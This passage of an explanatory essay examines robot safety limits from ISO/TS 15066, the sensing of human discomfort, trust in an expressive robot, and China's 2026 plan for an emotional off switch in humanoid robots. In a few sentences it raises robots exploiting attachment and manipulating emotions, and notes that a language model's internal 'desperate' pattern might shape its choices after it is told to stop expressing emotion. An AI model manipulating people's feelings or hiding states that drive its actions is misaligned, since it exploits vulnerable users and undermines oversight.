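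All these volunteers were healthy and of working age. DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to sick people, and nobody tested children. A limit suitable for a factory worker's arm may therefore be too high for a toddler or a frail patient. Behrens and colleagues add that a person's emotional state can shift the threshold, so someone who is frightened of a robot may feel its touch differently from a relaxed volunteer.

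### From permitted force to permitted speed

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats flesh as a spring. A spring with stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* has stored *F*²/2*k* of energy, so the permitted force determines how much energy the body part may absorb. A collision supplies ½μ*v*², where *v* is the closing speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part (1/μ = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ). Setting the two energies equal gives

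*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

Zanella and colleagues apply this to a Franka arm, a light robot with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for the human body. The face has a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. The two masses give a μ of about 2.45 kg, so the highest permitted speed is 65/√(2.45 × 75,000), or 0.15 m/s.

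For a brief knock, the specification doubles the force limit everywhere except the face and skull. The same arm may then move at these speeds:

| Body part | Force limit for a squeeze | Effective mass | Highest speed for a knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 75 kg | 0.47 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s |

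The arm is allowed to hit a hand faster than other body parts because a hand is light and gives way. A hand trapped against a worktop can't give way, so it absorbs all of the arm's energy. When the calculation includes this and uses the limit for squeezing, the highest safe speed falls to 0.22 m/s. The specification's formula doesn't account for trapping and would permit about 0.7 m/s. Zanella and colleagues conclude that it may underestimate the danger in such cases.

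A robot arm that can't detect which part of a person it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe if it hits the face. At that speed, 0.15 m/s, it needs almost seven seconds to cross a metre. Zanella and colleagues calculate that an arm could move more than ten times as fast if it could detect that it would hit only a less sensitive part and that nothing would trap that part. Better perception of people would therefore make the robot more useful without making them less safe.

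These limits fit the weak claim, because they let a controller override the task whenever the arm is moving too fast for the person nearby. They don't support the middle claim, since they would be the same for an arm that nothing could damage. The strong claim is only partly right, because somebody had to feel the danger but it didn't have to be the robot.

The limits also omit hazards that matter in a home, including heat and blades. They describe collisions, but lifting a patient involves sustained contact, which can strain muscles and joints without any impact. Zanella and colleagues find that current standards give sustained contact little attention.

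### Reading discomfort from the body

A robot would have to notice a particular patient's discomfort to detect a sore shoulder, because no table of limits can include that information. Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft explored this idea in a 2007 study. A robot arm moved in front of 36 people while sensors recorded their heart rate, sweating and the activity of a facial muscle. A statistical model used these signals to estimate how aroused each person was and whether the feeling was pleasant. When the arm moved fast, people reported less anxiety and surprise if its planner had chosen paths that would reduce the force of a possible collision.

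In 2006, Pramila Rani and colleagues at Vanderbilt University compared four learning methods for recognising states such as anxiety and frustration from bodily signals. The best was right about 86% of the time, but the volunteers were doing tasks on a computer, a setting that is easier to control than a kitchen. If a robot checked a calm person once a minute and misjudged them about 14% of the time, it would slow down needlessly about eight times an hour. That would be irritating, but far less dangerous than letting go of something when it didn't need to.

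Damian Hostettler and colleagues reported in 2025 on an industrial robot that adjusted its speed and movements to the operator's distance and pupil size. People felt safer and more comfortable with it, and had a lower mental load, than with a version that didn't adapt. This is good evidence that adapting to people makes them more comfortable, but it doesn't show that fewer of them get injured. Pupils also widen in dim light and when someone is thinking hard, so a robot could mistake concentration for alarm.

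A robot that read fear perfectly would still miss many dangers. Sweating starts one to three seconds after its cause, but the child running towards the boiling water reaches the robot in 1.2 seconds, and may be enjoying the run. A sleeping person shows no fear before an accident, and neither would the patient S.M. Conversely, a person may be terrified of a robot that is standing still. A robot therefore has good reason to be more careful than its distance and force limits require when someone shows discomfort, but little reason to be less careful when they seem calm.

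### Learning safety by touch

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) treats contact with robots as something people can learn to handle, whereas most of this work tries to prevent or limit it. Professional dancers, some of them disabled, worked with researchers in a series of three-day workshops. In the main set-up, one dancer moved a Franka arm by hand while a second arm copied the movement and a second dancer responded to it. Two team members stood by with emergency stop buttons.

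The arm had a built-in protection that locked it suddenly when the dancers moved it too fast or too far. They called this its "freeze" response. They asked the engineers about it and wiggled the arm to feel where the limit was, as they might with a human partner, but neither approach fully worked. Eventually they learned to move more slowly. Another time, someone replayed the wrong recording, the arm came surprisingly close to a table, and an operator pressed the stop.

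Benford and colleagues conclude that people should learn safety through repeated contact and reflection, as well as by reasoning about it beforehand. They also want robots that are better to hold and might notice cues people give one another. In one scene, a dancer brushed her back against a robot arm while the person at the stop button looked on uncomfortably, and that person's visible discomfort was a warning sign the dancer might not have felt in her own body.

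The study has no injury counts or comparison group, and professional dancers are unusually good at managing contact. Still, the freeze suggests that care robots could be improved by having their arms stiffen gradually as they approach their limits, so that a patient or nurse could feel the limit coming. The robot's internal state would then be useful to people because they could sense it, whether or not it resembled discomfort.

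### Robots that show emotion

Expressions might also make a robot easier to predict. A frightened posture could signal that a robot is about to back away, but so could a light or a sound. Ordinary movement can also show what a robot is about to do. Anca Dragan and colleagues showed in 2013 that people can work out sooner what a robot arm is reaching for if it exaggerates its path towards the object.

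*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on expressive robots, which studied people's trust in Pepper, a humanoid robot, as they talked and made decisions with it. The participants were 50 healthy men, and an operator secretly controlled the robot, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. With one group, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while with the other it spoke the same words without moving. In one task, each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for a different one. After two rounds without errors, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices illogically.

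The errors reduced trust in both versions of the robot and cut its influence on people's decisions by more than half. When the expressive robot made them, they also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds, as if someone had been rude. Men with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin during these errors trusted the expressive robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, interpret the oxytocin as a sign of suspicion, despite its reputation for promoting affection, so a machine that took it as a sign of attachment would have misread these men.

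In the main experiment the errors always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the result, although further analyses with a varied order weakly supported the same result. The errors were conversational, and nobody tested whether the men could predict Pepper's movements or would have kept out of its way. Nodding is also a sign of attention more than of emotion. The study therefore can't show whether an expressive robot is more or less safe to stand beside.

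Wariness may even protect people, because someone who distrusts a faulty robot will probably keep further away from it. The greater risk may come before the first mistake, when the robot's engaging manner could lead a patient to lean on it even though it can't hold him. De Visser advises designers that "reliability has to come first", which seems right for physical safety too.

### The affect dilemma

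In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz argues that there are moral reasons both for and against building robots with affect. People expect a robot that talks and acts somewhat like a human to respond to their feelings. If a robot helps an old woman out of bed and shows no reaction when she winces, she may conclude that it doesn't care and feel hurt.

A designer could make the robot fake concern for a person. Unconvincing concern upsets her in another way, while convincing concern may lead her to become attached to a machine that feels nothing for her, and the machine or its owner could exploit that attachment. Giving the robot genuine affect also has risks. If its feelings differ from hers, it may still misunderstand her, and if they closely resemble hers, it can suffer. Scheutz thinks it isn't obvious that such suffering would matter less because it occurs in a machine.

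Scheutz nevertheless favours building affective robots as the lesser evil, because stopping all work on intelligent machines seems unrealistic to him and affect might be useful. It could help a robot make good enough decisions when it has no time to find the best one. It might also guide ethical choices in situations that no programmer foresaw, where calculating every consequence would take too long. But Scheutz accepts that experiments are needed to find out whether affect works better than other methods.

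The case against affect is stronger if designers can avoid making people expect feelings from a robot. By Scheutz's own account, people expect them largely because the robot looks, moves or talks like a person. A patient hoist with padded arms and a plain voice might not disappoint anyone. It would still have to stop when the patient winced, but it wouldn't need a sympathetic face to do so. This option is less convincing for a companion robot, whose purpose is to be good company.

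### China's plan for an emotional off switch

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Robots would have to remind people continuously that they are robots, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. They would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. The public can comment on the plan from 3 to 9 December, so the requirements may change.

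The science ministry issued separate guidelines two days earlier. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call on developers to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation in robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Both documents also cover privacy, fairness and accountability. Their rules on emotion address only one part of Scheutz's dilemma, the harm a convincing display can do. The industry ministry plans to cover mechanical and electrical safety in other standards.

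An off switch makes sense if "emotional mode" means smiles, tones of voice and affectionate talk. The switch would be dangerous if it also turned off an internal fear variable that slowed the robot near children. In a robot built as Pessoa recommends, with emotion merged into every component, there might be nothing a user could safely switch off. The rule therefore favours designs that separate emotional displays from protective functions. In a robot run by a language model, a "desperate" pattern could still affect the model's choices after it was told to stop expressing emotion.

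### Modelling human affect or having affect

The contact limits already model a small part of human affect, and a planner that predicts a burn or recognises a wince models more of it. Such a model is a better guide to what hurts people than a robot's own pain would be, since a hot pan handle can burn a person without harming steel fingers. Predicting pain isn't enough to make the robot prevent it, as the comparison with sociopaths suggests, but a designer can make the prediction trigger a speed limit, a stop or a gentler grip. None of these responses requires the robot to be vulnerable.

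In a language model, the difference between modelling affect and having it is less clear. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same internal patterns represent both the user's emotions and the assistant's. A planner that becomes good at modelling a patient's fear may therefore acquire something like functional affect that nobody intended. This gives some support to Scheutz's view that machines will eventually need affective processes to respond properly to human affect, although it is not evidence that the machine feels emotions.

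A trial in a care home could compare the two approaches. Two robots with the same arms and sensors would help patients out of bed. The first would only predict the patient's pain and adjust its grip. The second would also have its own damage signal, which would rise with the patient's distress. If the first robot caused no more bruises or falls than the second, a robot would not need affect of its own for that job, though it might for others. If the second caused fewer, its designers would have to remove the damage signal and the link to the patient's distress one at a time to find out which had helped. Neither result would show whether the second robot felt anything.

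The trial would have to include patients who can't easily express pain, such as some people with advanced dementia. A robot that depends on reading human affect is most likely to fail with them, and they are among the people most likely to need lifting.
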